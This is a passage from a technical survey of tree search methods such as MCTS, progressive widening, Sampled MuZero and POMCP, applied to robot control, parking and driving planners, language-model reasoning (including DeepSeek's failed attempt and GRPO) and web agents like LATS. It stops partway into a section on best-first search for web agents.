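A Go player has at most 362 moves, but a robot's joint can turn by any angle within its range. MCTS estimates an action's value by averaging its results over many visits, but a search that draws actions at random from a continuous range almost never draws the same one twice. After 800 simulations, the root would have 800 different actions with one visit each, and the tree would be only one level deep. One visit is too few to distinguish a good action from a lucky one.

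Noise, hidden state and inaccurate simulators also make tree search harder in physical systems. Researchers have found partial remedies for each, but have tested most of them only in simulation.

### Continuous actions

The usual remedy is progressive widening, which limits how many actions the search may consider in a state. Coulom introduced it in 2007 for games with many moves, and later researchers adapted it to continuous actions. A common version of the limit is

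m(s) = c_pw · n(s)^κ,

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, m(s) is the number of actions allowed there, c_pw is a positive constant and κ is between 0 and 1. With c_pw at 1 and κ at ½, a state with 100 visits can have 10 actions and one with 800 visits can have 28. Each of those 28 actions gets about 29 visits on average, enough for a rough comparison.

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *A0C*, used this rule to extend AlphaZero to continuous actions. A continuous policy gives each action a probability density, which can be arbitrarily large and would distort the PUCT bonus, so their program uses the policy network to draw new actions rather than to scale the bonus. Visit counts still provide the training target, but only their ratios matter. If one action has three times as many visits as another, the network learns to give it about three times the density.

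The only test was swinging a simulated pendulum upright, a task with one action dimension. The agent learned the task, and searches of 10 simulations per step worked best. Longer searches left time for fewer episodes, so the network trained less often. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) extended MuZero and also used progressive widening. On simulated tasks with few action dimensions, it did much better than a standard method without search.

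A weakness of progressive widening, Schramm and Boularias point out, is that it decides when to add an action from the visit count alone, whatever rewards the search has found. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes an alternative that divides each dimension of the action into five fixed settings. An arm with seven joints then has 5^7, or 78,125, possible actions. To avoid listing them all, the program chooses the setting for each joint separately, which requires statistics for only 35 settings. However, such a policy can't make one joint's setting depend on another's, such as bending the elbow only when the shoulder turns.

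*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws K actions from the policy network at each new node and searches only those. The selection rule has to be corrected because actions with high policy probability are already more likely to be sampled, and multiplying their exploration bonus by that probability would count it twice. When the samples come directly from the policy, the corrected rule replaces the probability with 1/K for each time the action was drawn.

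In Go, Sampled MuZero came close to full strength by sampling 50 moves per position instead of searching all 362. It also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions, and beat earlier published results with less than a tenth of the experience. In other tasks with many dimensions, five samples per node were enough to learn. The size of the action space is therefore probably not the main obstacle to tree search on robots. But the search samples actions from the current policy, with some noise added only at the root, so it may never try an action to which the policy gives a very low probability.

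### Noise and hidden state

Hubert and colleagues also tested Sampled MuZero on a benchmark that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built to imitate the difficulties of real systems. The benchmark adds complications such as delays, noise and missing observations to four simulated tasks. The table shows the average reward per episode for Sampled MuZero, then for the best of three agents that do not use tree search.

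| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 861 / 734 | 517 / 399 | 245 / 138 |
| Two-legged walker | 960 / 512 | 449 / 94 | 71 / 63 |
| Four-legged walker | 987 / 866 | 946 / 466 | 348 / 352 |
| Humanoid | 289 / 103 | 109 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

Planning gave Sampled MuZero a large lead at the easy and medium levels of complication. At the hard level, it had a clear lead only on the pole and cart, and no agent made progress with the humanoid.

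Hidden state creates a further problem because the state from which the search should start is uncertain. A robot's sensors may not show whether a plug is over the hole or resting on the rim. Planners for such tasks use a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state. POMCP, a 2010 algorithm by David Silver and Joel Veness, represents the belief as a collection of sample states and starts each simulation from one of them at random. The tree branches on actions and observations instead of states, since the robot will have to choose its actions using only its observations.

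Suppose the plug is over the hole in 70 of 100 samples and on the rim in the other 30. Pushing then succeeds in about 70% of simulations. Moving slightly sideways first may have a higher value, even though it doesn't insert the plug, because the robot can tell from the contact which case is true. After the robot makes this move, the program keeps the samples whose predicted observation matches what the robot felt, and plans again.

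POMCP estimates values with rollouts. *BetaZero* (2023) replaces the rollouts with learned policy and value networks, as AlphaZero did for Go. Updating beliefs during the search takes a lot of computation, so BetaZero can run relatively few simulations. To learn more from each search, it trains the policy on visit counts weighted by the actions' values. The method worked on large problems where some handmade heuristics failed.

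BetaZero's networks receive only summary statistics of the belief, which can hide important details. For example, if the plug is equally likely to be left or right of the hole, its average position is directly over the hole, even though the plug is never there.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can also have the wrong probabilities. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, changed the backup step of MCTS to plan for the worst case among all models close to the simulator:

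Q(s, a) = R_worst(s, a) + γ · min_P Σ P(s′)·V(s′).

Here R_worst is the lowest expected reward among these models, and P ranges over their probabilities for the next state s′.

For example, suppose a fast push inserts the plug 90% of the time and jams otherwise, so its value is 0.90. A slow push inserts it 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it in a position with a value of 0.6, so its value is 0.88. Ordinary search selects the fast push. If the simulator's probabilities could be wrong by 10 percentage points, the worst-case values are 0.80 for the fast push and 0.84 for the slow one, so robust search selects the slow push.

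Dam and colleagues tested the method on a betting game, an option-pricing problem and the slippery grid world FrozenLake. In one FrozenLake test, the planner's simulator used a 30% chance of slipping when the true chance was 10%. Standard search reached the goal in 15% of episodes and the best robust version in 58%. When the simulator was correct, the same robust version still did better, reaching the goal in 32% of episodes compared with 10% for standard search, so its advantage can't come only from allowing for simulator errors. They suggest that cautious plans may be more reliable in general.

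Planning for the worst case could be harmful when rewards are rare. If only one exact sequence of actions succeeds, the worst case may be failure whatever the robot does. All actions would then have the same value, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

### How errors grow with depth

A model's errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. Let e be the error that each predicted step adds, and let L be the factor by which the physical system magnifies an existing error. After d steps the total is

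error = e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(d−1)).

If e is 1 mm and L is 1, the prediction is off by 20 mm after 20 steps. With L at 1.2, the error is 26 mm after 10 steps and 187 mm after 20. With L at 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 mm. A funnel-shaped opening that guides the plug to the centre has an L below 1, while a plug balanced on the rim has an L above 1 because a tiny difference decides which way it falls.

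Planning can magnify these errors further. A planner chooses the action with the best predicted result, which is often a result the model overestimates. *Grounded in Contact* (2026) measured this on a real robot, using models that predict the effect of skills such as pushing and picking up. A model that gave a single outcome predicted that 12 of the 15 chosen picks would succeed, but only 7 did. With models that gave a range of possible outcomes, the robot succeeded about twice as often.

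Even with an exact model, deep search in a noisy task can require too many samples. Suppose a planner considers 10 actions in each state and samples 10 next states for each action. Looking five steps ahead takes 100^5, or 10 billion, states. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids this by using the same set of next states for all the actions at one depth. With 1,000 states at each depth, looking five steps ahead takes only 5,000. For each action, the planner gives more weight to the shared states that the action is more likely to lead to.

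Lev-Yehudi and Indelman proved that the number of samples can then grow polynomially with depth instead of exponentially, provided that different actions lead to sufficiently similar sets of states. In a simulated lunar landing task, their planner performed well with about 0.1 seconds per decision, while two tree searches with progressive widening got worse on average as their time increased from 0.01 to 1 second. The new planner ran on a GPU and the tree searches on a CPU, so hardware accounts for part of the difference in speed. In all three test tasks, the new planner had a simple controller to suggest actions, so it didn't have to discover a solution from random movements.

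### Driving and parking

Short searches work better for cars than for most robots. Simple equations describe how a car moves at low speed, and the planner mainly has to avoid contact rather than predict its effects. A search that looks only a few seconds ahead can also score a path on how near it ends to the parking space, how sharply it brakes and how close it passes to a wall, so the planner gets feedback without first having to complete the whole manoeuvre by chance.

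At its AI Day in August 2021, Tesla compared three searches for a path to a space in a car park. A conventional search guided by straight-line distance expanded about 400,000 nodes. Adding a navigation route reduced this to about 22,000, and MCTS guided by a neural network needed fewer than 300. According to *Tesla autopilot planning* (2023), a set of notes on the company's planner, the search scored paths on safety, comfort, efficiency and similarity to an expert's driving. The comparison was Tesla's own demonstration of one manoeuvre. Fewer nodes also don't necessarily mean faster planning, because a neural network takes longer to evaluate each one.

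In *Speeding Up Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning in MCTS for Automated Parking*, Zheng, Zhang and Xu (2024) used reinforcement learning to guide Monte Carlo tree search when the planner can observe all of its surroundings. In *Improved A-Search Guided Tree for Autonomous Trailer Planning*, Leu, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied a different tree search to parking a vehicle with three trailers, and trained a neural network to estimate the remaining cost from any position.

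Road traffic is harder to simulate because other drivers react. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) use MCTS to find a set of safe trajectories. A network trained to infer what human drivers prefer then picks the most human-like one. The researchers tested the planner in simulation and in real-world driving, so tree search has worked on physical vehicles.

Learned planners don't always beat handwritten ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports a competition on nuPlan, a benchmark of driving scenarios from four cities. The winner combined handwritten rules with a learned refinement and scored 0.895. The next three entries relied more on learned models and scored between 0.829 and 0.875. The rules worked well partly because engineers can describe much of good driving directly. It is still difficult to weigh the criteria against each other and predict what other people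 will do, but the planner rarely lacks feedback.

### What roboticists use instead of tree search

Robot manipulation has relied mainly on other methods, such as Q-learning from stored trials, which needs no simulator. Google's QT-Opt system learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts and in 2018 succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not seen. Grasping suited this approach because even a crude program sometimes picks something up, so the stored trials contained many successes.

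Imitation learning needs no rewards because it trains a policy to copy demonstrations. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A VLA outputs its next movements without predicting their results, so small errors can build up until the robot reaches a situation unlike any in its training data.

A third method plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, which roboticists often call a world model. The planner usually relies on the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws many action sequences at random, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a real robot hand used 256 candidate sequences of five steps each time it planned. The robot stopped between movements to observe and plan.

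These planners typically compare the predicted result with a picture of the goal, so every action sequence gets a score, even if none reaches the goal. In *Traj-LeWM* (2026), a Franka arm had to reach positions 1.5 seconds ahead in a recorded movement. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials when the score also took the path into account and in 10 of 20 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For longer tasks, *PILOT* (2026) generates pictures of intermediate goals and starts CEM from the actions a VLA suggests.

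Comparing pictures can mislead the planner when the robot must first move away from the goal. To push a block to the left, the robot may have to go around to its right side, and the first part of that route brings the block no closer to the goal. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) compared several planners on tasks of this kind, all using the same learned model. The planners included CEM, MCTS and MPPI, which is similar to CEM but averages sequences according to their scores. The paper's own planner grows a tree towards the parts of the model's state space that it has explored least, then refines the best path with CEM.

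The table shows the number of simulated problems each planner solved out of 50 and its median planning time for those it solved.

| Planner | Maze | Doorway | Pushing a T-shaped block | Shaping a rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 48, 10 s | 43, 1.2 s | 31, 3.1 s | 24, 4.8 s |
| CEM | 50, 16 s | 44, 1.6 s | 46, 13 s | 23, 29 s |
| MPPI | 49, 4.6 s | 36, 5.1 s | 45, 14 s | 10, 37 s |
| Exploring tree with refinement | 49, 2.4 s | 45, 0.4 s | 49, 3.4 s | 25, 2.1 s |

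MCTS did about as well as CEM on three of the four tasks and took less time, but it was much worse at pushing the block. The exploring tree did well on all four. This agrees with Schramm and Boularias's maze results, in which covering the space mattered more than following the reward.

On a real robot that pushed blocks, the exploring tree solved 29 of 30 problems, compared with 23 each for CEM and MPPI. The gap was largest on problems that required a detour, where the tree solved 9 of 10 and the other two methods solved 5 each. Tree search in a learned model can therefore work on physical hardware, at least when the robot has a picture of the goal and can stop to plan.

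### Adding search to robot policies

Since 2025, several groups have combined tree search with vision-language-action models (VLAs). The VLA supplies the policy prior, as AlphaGo's policy network did, and a simulator or world model predicts the results of actions.

*VLA-Reasoner* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds Monte Carlo tree search to a vision-language-action model (VLA), using a world model that predicts camera images. The search considers actions close to the VLA's suggestion, drawn from a distribution fitted to demonstrations. A small network scores each predicted image by how far through a successful demonstration it appears to be, with scores rising evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The robot then carries out a weighted average of the VLA's action (60%) and the search's (40%).

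Guo and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with five tasks, such as stacking cups and putting a grape in a basket. For each task, they collected 20 demonstrations and recorded 10 failures to train the world model. In 100 trials, search raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source model, from 22% to 41%. The success rate of π0-FAST, a stronger commercial model, rose from about 64% to 74%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. They do not report how long each decision took.

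Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, worked entirely in simulation and gave the search an exact copy of the environment. Each action was a short series of movements from a library of about 2,000, and a typical task took about 100 actions. Because this allows roughly 2000^100 possible sequences, the vision-language-action model narrowed the search to a few likely actions at each node.

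The search follows the VLA's preferences, runs the VLA from each new node, and stops as soon as one simulated attempt succeeds. It uses no value function. Because the simulator is exact, repeating the same actions completes the task. The table shows results for two groups of tasks at different stages of the VLA's training, with 100 trials per row and a limit of ten minutes per trial. Times are averaged over successful trials.

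| Tasks | Training steps | VLA alone | With search | Time alone | Time with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 10,000 | 0% | 2% | – | 289 s |
| Moving objects | 50,000 | 6% | 73% | 9 s | 145 s |
| Moving objects | 100,000 | 32% | 82% | 8 s | 42 s |
| Long tasks | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Long tasks | 50,000 | 0% | 6% | – | 274 s |
| Long tasks | 100,000 | 37% | 74% | 23 s | 88 s |

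The largest gain from search came when the vision-language-action (VLA) model succeeded occasionally, and search rarely helped when the model never succeeded. Repeated attempts alone could explain much of that largest gain. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, 20 attempts would include at least one success 71% of the time.

*Reflective Planning* (2025) describes a search closer to AlphaGo Zero's, with 50 iterations per decision in a simulator. A vision-language model proposes up to five actions at each node. To estimate the node's value, an expert policy that can already do the task continues the task from that node.

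Planning time remains a practical limit on real robots. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a robot arm rearranged coloured blocks, with a vision-language model proposing plans and a world model checking them. Planning took 3.4 to 30 seconds per call across the four methods the paper compared. That is far less than the hours a search would need if the robot carried out every simulation, but it is practical only when nothing moves during planning.

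### A missing simulator or a missing reward

Some of this evidence suggests that world models will provide the simulator that robots have lacked. In 2018, Stein argued that video models could not predict far enough ahead for a robot to search with them. By 2026, a tree planner using learned models had solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems on a real robot. Even a model with limited accuracy can be useful if the robot carries out only the first few actions of each plan before observing and planning again.

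However, the search still needs a way to judge which of the outcomes predicted by a world model are good. In these experiments, that information came from people or from a policy that could already do the task, so none of the robots had to discover an unknown rewarded state. Guo and colleagues learned values from successful demonstrations, Gao and colleagues supplied a picture of the goal, and *Reflective Planning* used an expert policy.

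Neary and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that a better model alone may not be enough. Their search used an exact simulator, which no world model could improve on, yet it succeeded in at most 6% of trials on task groups where the VLA alone always failed. The search stayed close to the VLA's suggestions and had only ten minutes, so one that explored more widely might have done better. Go-Explore succeeded on its shelf task and *AlphaNIST* succeeded on assembly, both in simulation and without a dense reward.

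A fast simulator can therefore make up for a rare reward by allowing enough attempts to find it. It is less clear that a learned world model could do the same. A physics simulator can calculate that a plug will slide into a socket even if no robot has ever inserted one, but a world model trained only on failed attempts has no example of success to learn from.

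## Tree search over language-model reasoning, from 2023

When a language model solves a maths problem in writing, a program can restore any earlier state exactly, which it can't do in a robot's environment. The state is the problem plus the reasoning so far. An action is the next step, such as a line of algebra, and taking it adds that line to the text. To try a different step, the program deletes the line and has the model write another. An attempt counts as a win if its final answer is correct, which a program can often check. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that treat reasoning as a game of this kind.

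A small example is Game24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 using each of four numbers once. Given 2, 5, 8 and 11, a model could write 11 − 5 = 6, then 8 ÷ 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. Starting with 11 + 8 = 19 leaves no way to reach 24, but a model that writes a single solution from start to finish may continue from there anyway. A tree search can go back and try another first step.

Search looked promising in 2023 and 2024 because language models then rarely corrected their own mistakes. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the model never corrects an error, a 20-step solution is right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The language model could propose steps, as AlphaGo's policy network proposes moves, and a second model could score them. Solutions found by search could then become training data, as in AlphaZero. Goedecke recalls in *MCTS and LLMs* that a leak about an OpenAI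 project known as Q* added to the excitement. Goedecke expected the method to help with mathematics but saw no path from it to a superhuman general-purpose planner.

Wei and colleagues report that tree search typically gains 10–40% on problems with checkable answers, compared with a model that always writes its most probable next word. That baseline is weak, because best-of-N, a simpler method that samples many complete answers and chooses the best one, also beats it.

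### DeepSeek's attempt

DeepSeek tried and failed to reproduce AlphaZero's training loop while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The company described the failure at the release and again in the supplement to its *Nature* paper (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that the search could treat each step as a move. They then used MCTS, with a value model they had trained in advance, to search for answers to a set of problems. They trained both the language model and the value model on the answers it found, and repeated the cycle.

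The first difficulty was the number of possible texts. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a passage of only 72 tokens has 10^360 possible versions, as many as there are move sequences in Go. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each node, but the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

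The second difficulty was the value model, which guides every step of the search. AlphaGo improved because its value network improved, and DeepSeek could not reproduce this improvement with text. The supplement explains elsewhere that such values are hard to learn because often only the final answer earns a reward, and a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. Reasoning that contains a mistake can therefore still lead to a correct answer.

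DeepSeek found that MCTS can improve answers when it has a value model trained in advance, but its attempt to use the search to improve the models over repeated rounds failed. DeepSeek published no figures for this experiment and cautioned that the failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

The number of possible texts is probably the weaker of the two explanations, because AlphaProof's moves are also free text and its search works well. But in AlphaProof, Lean rejects every invalid step and shows exactly what remains to be proved, while ordinary written reasoning has no such check. DeepSeek's search could restore any earlier state perfectly, so the lack of a simulator can't have been the obstacle.

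### Steps that never repeat

In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jang gives another reason AlphaGo's search works poorly for language. PUCT compares moves by returning to each many times, but a language model rarely writes the same step twice. Even steps with the same meaning usually differ in wording.

Most steps then get only one visit, as happens when a robot joint can turn by any angle. An untried step has twice the exploration bonus of a step with the same prior that has been visited once, so the search tends to try new steps rather than return to earlier ones to find out whether they were good.

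Jang also suspects that PUCT may be too greedy. It could favour steps that are obviously correct but do nothing to solve the problem, such as restating the question.

The usual remedy is to sample a few steps at each node and search only those, as Sampled MuZero does with robot actions. Later visits return to the same steps, so if none of them is useful, more visits won't help. DeepSeek had a similar problem when it limited expansion.

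### How accurate the scores must be

A search over a fixed set of sampled steps still depends on its scores. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a verifier must be for tree search to beat best-of-N. Their language model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For best-of-N, it wrote five complete programs and the verifier picked one. For tree search, it wrote programs a piece at a time, and the verifier scored completed versions of each partial program.

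The researchers first simulated verifiers of different accuracy by inverting the true score at random. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the verifier was 80% accurate or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform best-of-N.

They then tested real language models as verifiers, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. On the database tasks, the best model, GPT-4-Turbo, gave the correct program the higher score about 76% of the time. Running each program and showing the verifier the result raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 79.6%. The table shows the share of problems solved with one of these improved verifiers and with a perfect one.

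| Task | Best-of-N, improved verifier | Tree search, improved verifier | Best-of-N, perfect verifier | Tree search, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 70.3% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 23.7% | 21.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 47.6% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Tree search had a statistically significant advantage only on Spider with the perfect verifier. On GSM8K, it was so slow that the researchers tested it on only 100 problems. On Bird, best-of-N took 16 to 24 seconds per problem and tree search took 263 to 405 seconds.

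Even a perfect verifier did not always help at the start of a search. Chen and colleagues examined 25 Bird problems that tree search failed to solve but another method solved by repeatedly correcting a complete program. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. Such ties can occur when the search has not yet found a correct program and every step scores 0. An agent faces the same situation before it finds a rare reward.

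These models are now old, but *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) reports a similar problem with a verifier trained specifically to score reasoning steps. The study tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its matching step-scoring model. Tree search used more compute than best-of-N but did not perform significantly better. The scores also became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, whereas Go positions are easiest to judge near the end of the game.

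More searching can make verifier errors more harmful, because the search favors high-scoring steps and some high scores are mistakes. If a verifier overrates one wrong step in ten, a search that compares ten wrong steps has a 65% chance of including at least one overrated step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows mathematically that wrong lines of reasoning become more likely to receive mistakenly high scores as they get longer. Its proposed method allows for plausible errors in the scores and keeps promising alternatives open. This improved search by 17–35% on average without retraining any model.

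### Changing the selection rule

More search can hurt for reasons other than bad scores. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) kept the language model and value network fixed and changed how the search chose between steps. Each step was one line of text, and the search sampled a limited number of candidate lines at each node.

ReSCALE, a method from Ugadiarov and colleagues, replaces PUCT at the root with the selection method of Gumbel MuZero. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, for example, it runs three rounds of eight simulations: all eight steps get one each, the best four get two more, and the best two get four more. In AlphaZero's search, a step that looks good early can take most of the visits, and the program then favours the most visited step. The researchers found this imbalance in problems that the AlphaZero-style search got wrong,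 and it became worse with longer searches.

The table shows average accuracy for Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023. The large budget was about 17,000 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 5,000 on Game24.

| Task | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
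| Game24 | ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

ReSCALE clearly prevented the drop on GSM8K, but it gained only half a point from the medium to the large budget, less than the variation between settings. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the rounds of elimination lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the random noise used to pick candidates lowered it by 1.7 points.

Best-of-32 scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on Game24, so search helped far more with the puzzle. One likely reason is that Game24 is much closer to a board game. Four numbers allow at most 36 different first steps (six pairs with six possible calculations each), so a small sample can cover many of them, whereas reasoning about a word problem has no such limit.

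### Searching over blocks of text

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had the model write blocks of 4,096 tokens, each several pages long, and scored the text only at the end of each block. This meant they did not have to define a reasoning step.

To train the value model, the researchers collected 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 maths problems and cut each solution off at four random points. A small reasoning model then continued from each cut to a final answer. The value model learned to predict from the partial text whether the continuation would be correct, incorrect or unfinished, which requires no labels for individual steps. But they discarded about 10% of the problems because all 56 continuations for each one failed, so the value model learned nothing from problems on which success was too rare.

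The search keeps several partial solutions, writes two continuations of each and keeps the better ones. At the end, it chooses the answer by a vote over the finished solutions, weighted by their values. This is a tree search but not MCTS, since it keeps no visit counts and never returns to a partial solution it has dropped.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a budget of 256 solutions, the search averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 39.7% for a simple majority vote. A vote over complete solutions, weighted by the same value model, reached 43.2%. More than half of the gain over the majority vote therefore came from using the values to choose between finished answers, and the search added about 2.5 points. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 solutions, search scored 61.0% and a majority vote 59.6%, a difference that may be due to chance.

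### Learning from whole answers

The method that prevailed is reinforcement learning on complete answers that a program can check, with no tree and no value model. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this kind of training as the core of most recent progress on reasoning benchmarks.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and gives each one a reward r. It then calculates

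A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes every token in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an A of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58.

GRPO compares each whole answer's reward with the group's average instead of using a value model to judge individual steps. It therefore reinforces useful and useless steps in a correct answer alike, much as AlphaGo's policy gradient did with the moves of a winning game. It also still needs some correct answers, because if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

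In DeepSeek's early experiments, training models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters in this way brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The method worked once the researchers moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A large model trained on a lot of mathematics can already solve some problems before this training begins, so it has successes to learn from.

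During training, the models learned to check their work, abandon a failing approach and try another within one continuous text. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. GPT-4o, which usually answers without this kind of reasoning, solved 9.3%, and taking a majority vote over 64 of its answers raised this only to 13.4%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

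### Using the tree during training

Reinforcement learning on whole answers improves a model more and more slowly as training continues. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) added tree search to this training to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses and to credit each step separately.

DeepSearch runs the tree search only on problems that the model seldom solves, and stores any correct solution to avoid repeating the search. The model writes several next steps from a partial solution and continues until it reaches final answers, which a program checks. A correct answer raises the values of the steps that led to it. If every answer is wrong, the search selects the one the model was most confident in and uses it as an example of what to avoid. The search then compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the most promising one, instead of working down from the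 root each time.

Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already received about 24,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The table shows its average score on six maths benchmarks after further training.

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.70% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,883 | 62.02% |
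| DeepSearch | 330 | 62.95% |

The gain is small, but it took much less compute than ordinary training would have needed for a similar gain, and ordinary training might not have reached it at all. A first version with basic MCTS scored 60.27%, worse than no further training. Changing how the program turned search results into training targets accounted for most of the improvement over that version, and the new way of choosing branches added the last 0.6 points. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) also uses tree search to collect training answers, branching where the model is uncertain about what its next words should mean.

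### Is an explicit tree necessary?

R1 shows that a language model can reason well without tree search, at least when it starts with some ability and has many checkable problems to train on. Patel suggests in the interview that such models learn to do something like MCTS by themselves. They try alternatives and go back, but they don't keep visit counts or average values over branches. When they go back, the failed attempt stays in their text, whereas a tree search returns to a clean copy of an earlier state. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines when keeping failed attempts in the text makes later attempts better than independent ones.

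A model's earlier attempts can also make its later ones worse. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several families of reasoning models on maths and coding problems and found that separate attempts did better than attempts written one after another. This was mainly because the models tended to copy patterns from their previous attempts and so explored less. R1 has a similar weakness. Its first attempt solves 79.8% of the AIME problems, but 90.0% are solved by at least one of 64 separate attempts, and a majority vote solves 86.7%. DeepSeek suggests that voting or MCTS could complement R1's long reasoning.

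Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found that models that backtracked in their text did better than parallel sampling on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a number puzzle similar to Game24. They also found that training on fixed examples of search could lock a model into a poor strategy, while reinforcement learning brought large gains to models that could already backtrack. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models* (2024) built correct solutions into the search examples as landmarks and got better results on CountDown and coding tasks.

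Jang doesn't rule out a return of explicit forward search, though perhaps in a different form from AlphaGo's. Mathematics seems a better candidate for such search than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often return to an earlier step and tell which paths look good.

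## Agents on websites and in software, from 2023

In 2023, researchers began applying tree search to agents that use websites or edit software, starting with tasks in which returning to an earlier step was easy. A language model solving a maths problem can do this by deleting text, but an agent may already have placed an order or deleted a file, and removing the action from its record doesn't undo it.

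### Language Agent Tree Search

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes LATS, a form of MCTS in which one language model proposes actions, scores the results and comments on failures. Each node holds the task, the actions so far and the environment's response to each.

1. It follows the highest UCT scores to the edge of the tree.
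2. The language model writes several possible next actions, usually five. The environment carries out each one, which creates new nodes.
3. The model scores each new node.
4. The search continues from the best-scoring nodes until the attempt ends.
5. The final reward updates the averages along the path. After a failure, the model also writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which it can read in later attempts.

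The score in step 3 is

V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s),

where LM is the model's own rating of the attempt so far, SC is higher for actions that the model proposed repeatedly, and λ sets the balance. LATS needs no training, because the language model replaces both of AlphaGo's networks.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, answered 32% correctly. LATS answered 63% correctly, using up to 50 attempts per question. The environment told the agent whether each answer was right, which a real user usually couldn't do. Giving ReAct 250 separate attempts per question raised its score to only 42%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain.

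The results were weaker on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. LATS bought an item that met every requirement in 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 28% for ReAct and 59.6% for human experts. The average score, which gives credit for each requirement met, rose much more, from 53.8 to 75.9, so search often found a better product that still didn't meet every requirement.

LATS has to be able to return to earlier states. In question answering, it can do this by copying the earlier text back into the prompt, because looking up a Wikipedia page doesn't change the environment. Zhou and colleagues list this requirement and the method's greater need for computation as its two main limitations.

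### Best-first search on web pages

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) applied search to agents that click and type on working web pages. They used WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks with realistic copies of websites such as shops and forums. Researchers can reset these copies because they host the sites themselves.

The method is best-first search, which keeps a list of pages to examine, ordered by priority. Unlike MCTS, it doesn't count visits or average values over branches. It repeats four steps.

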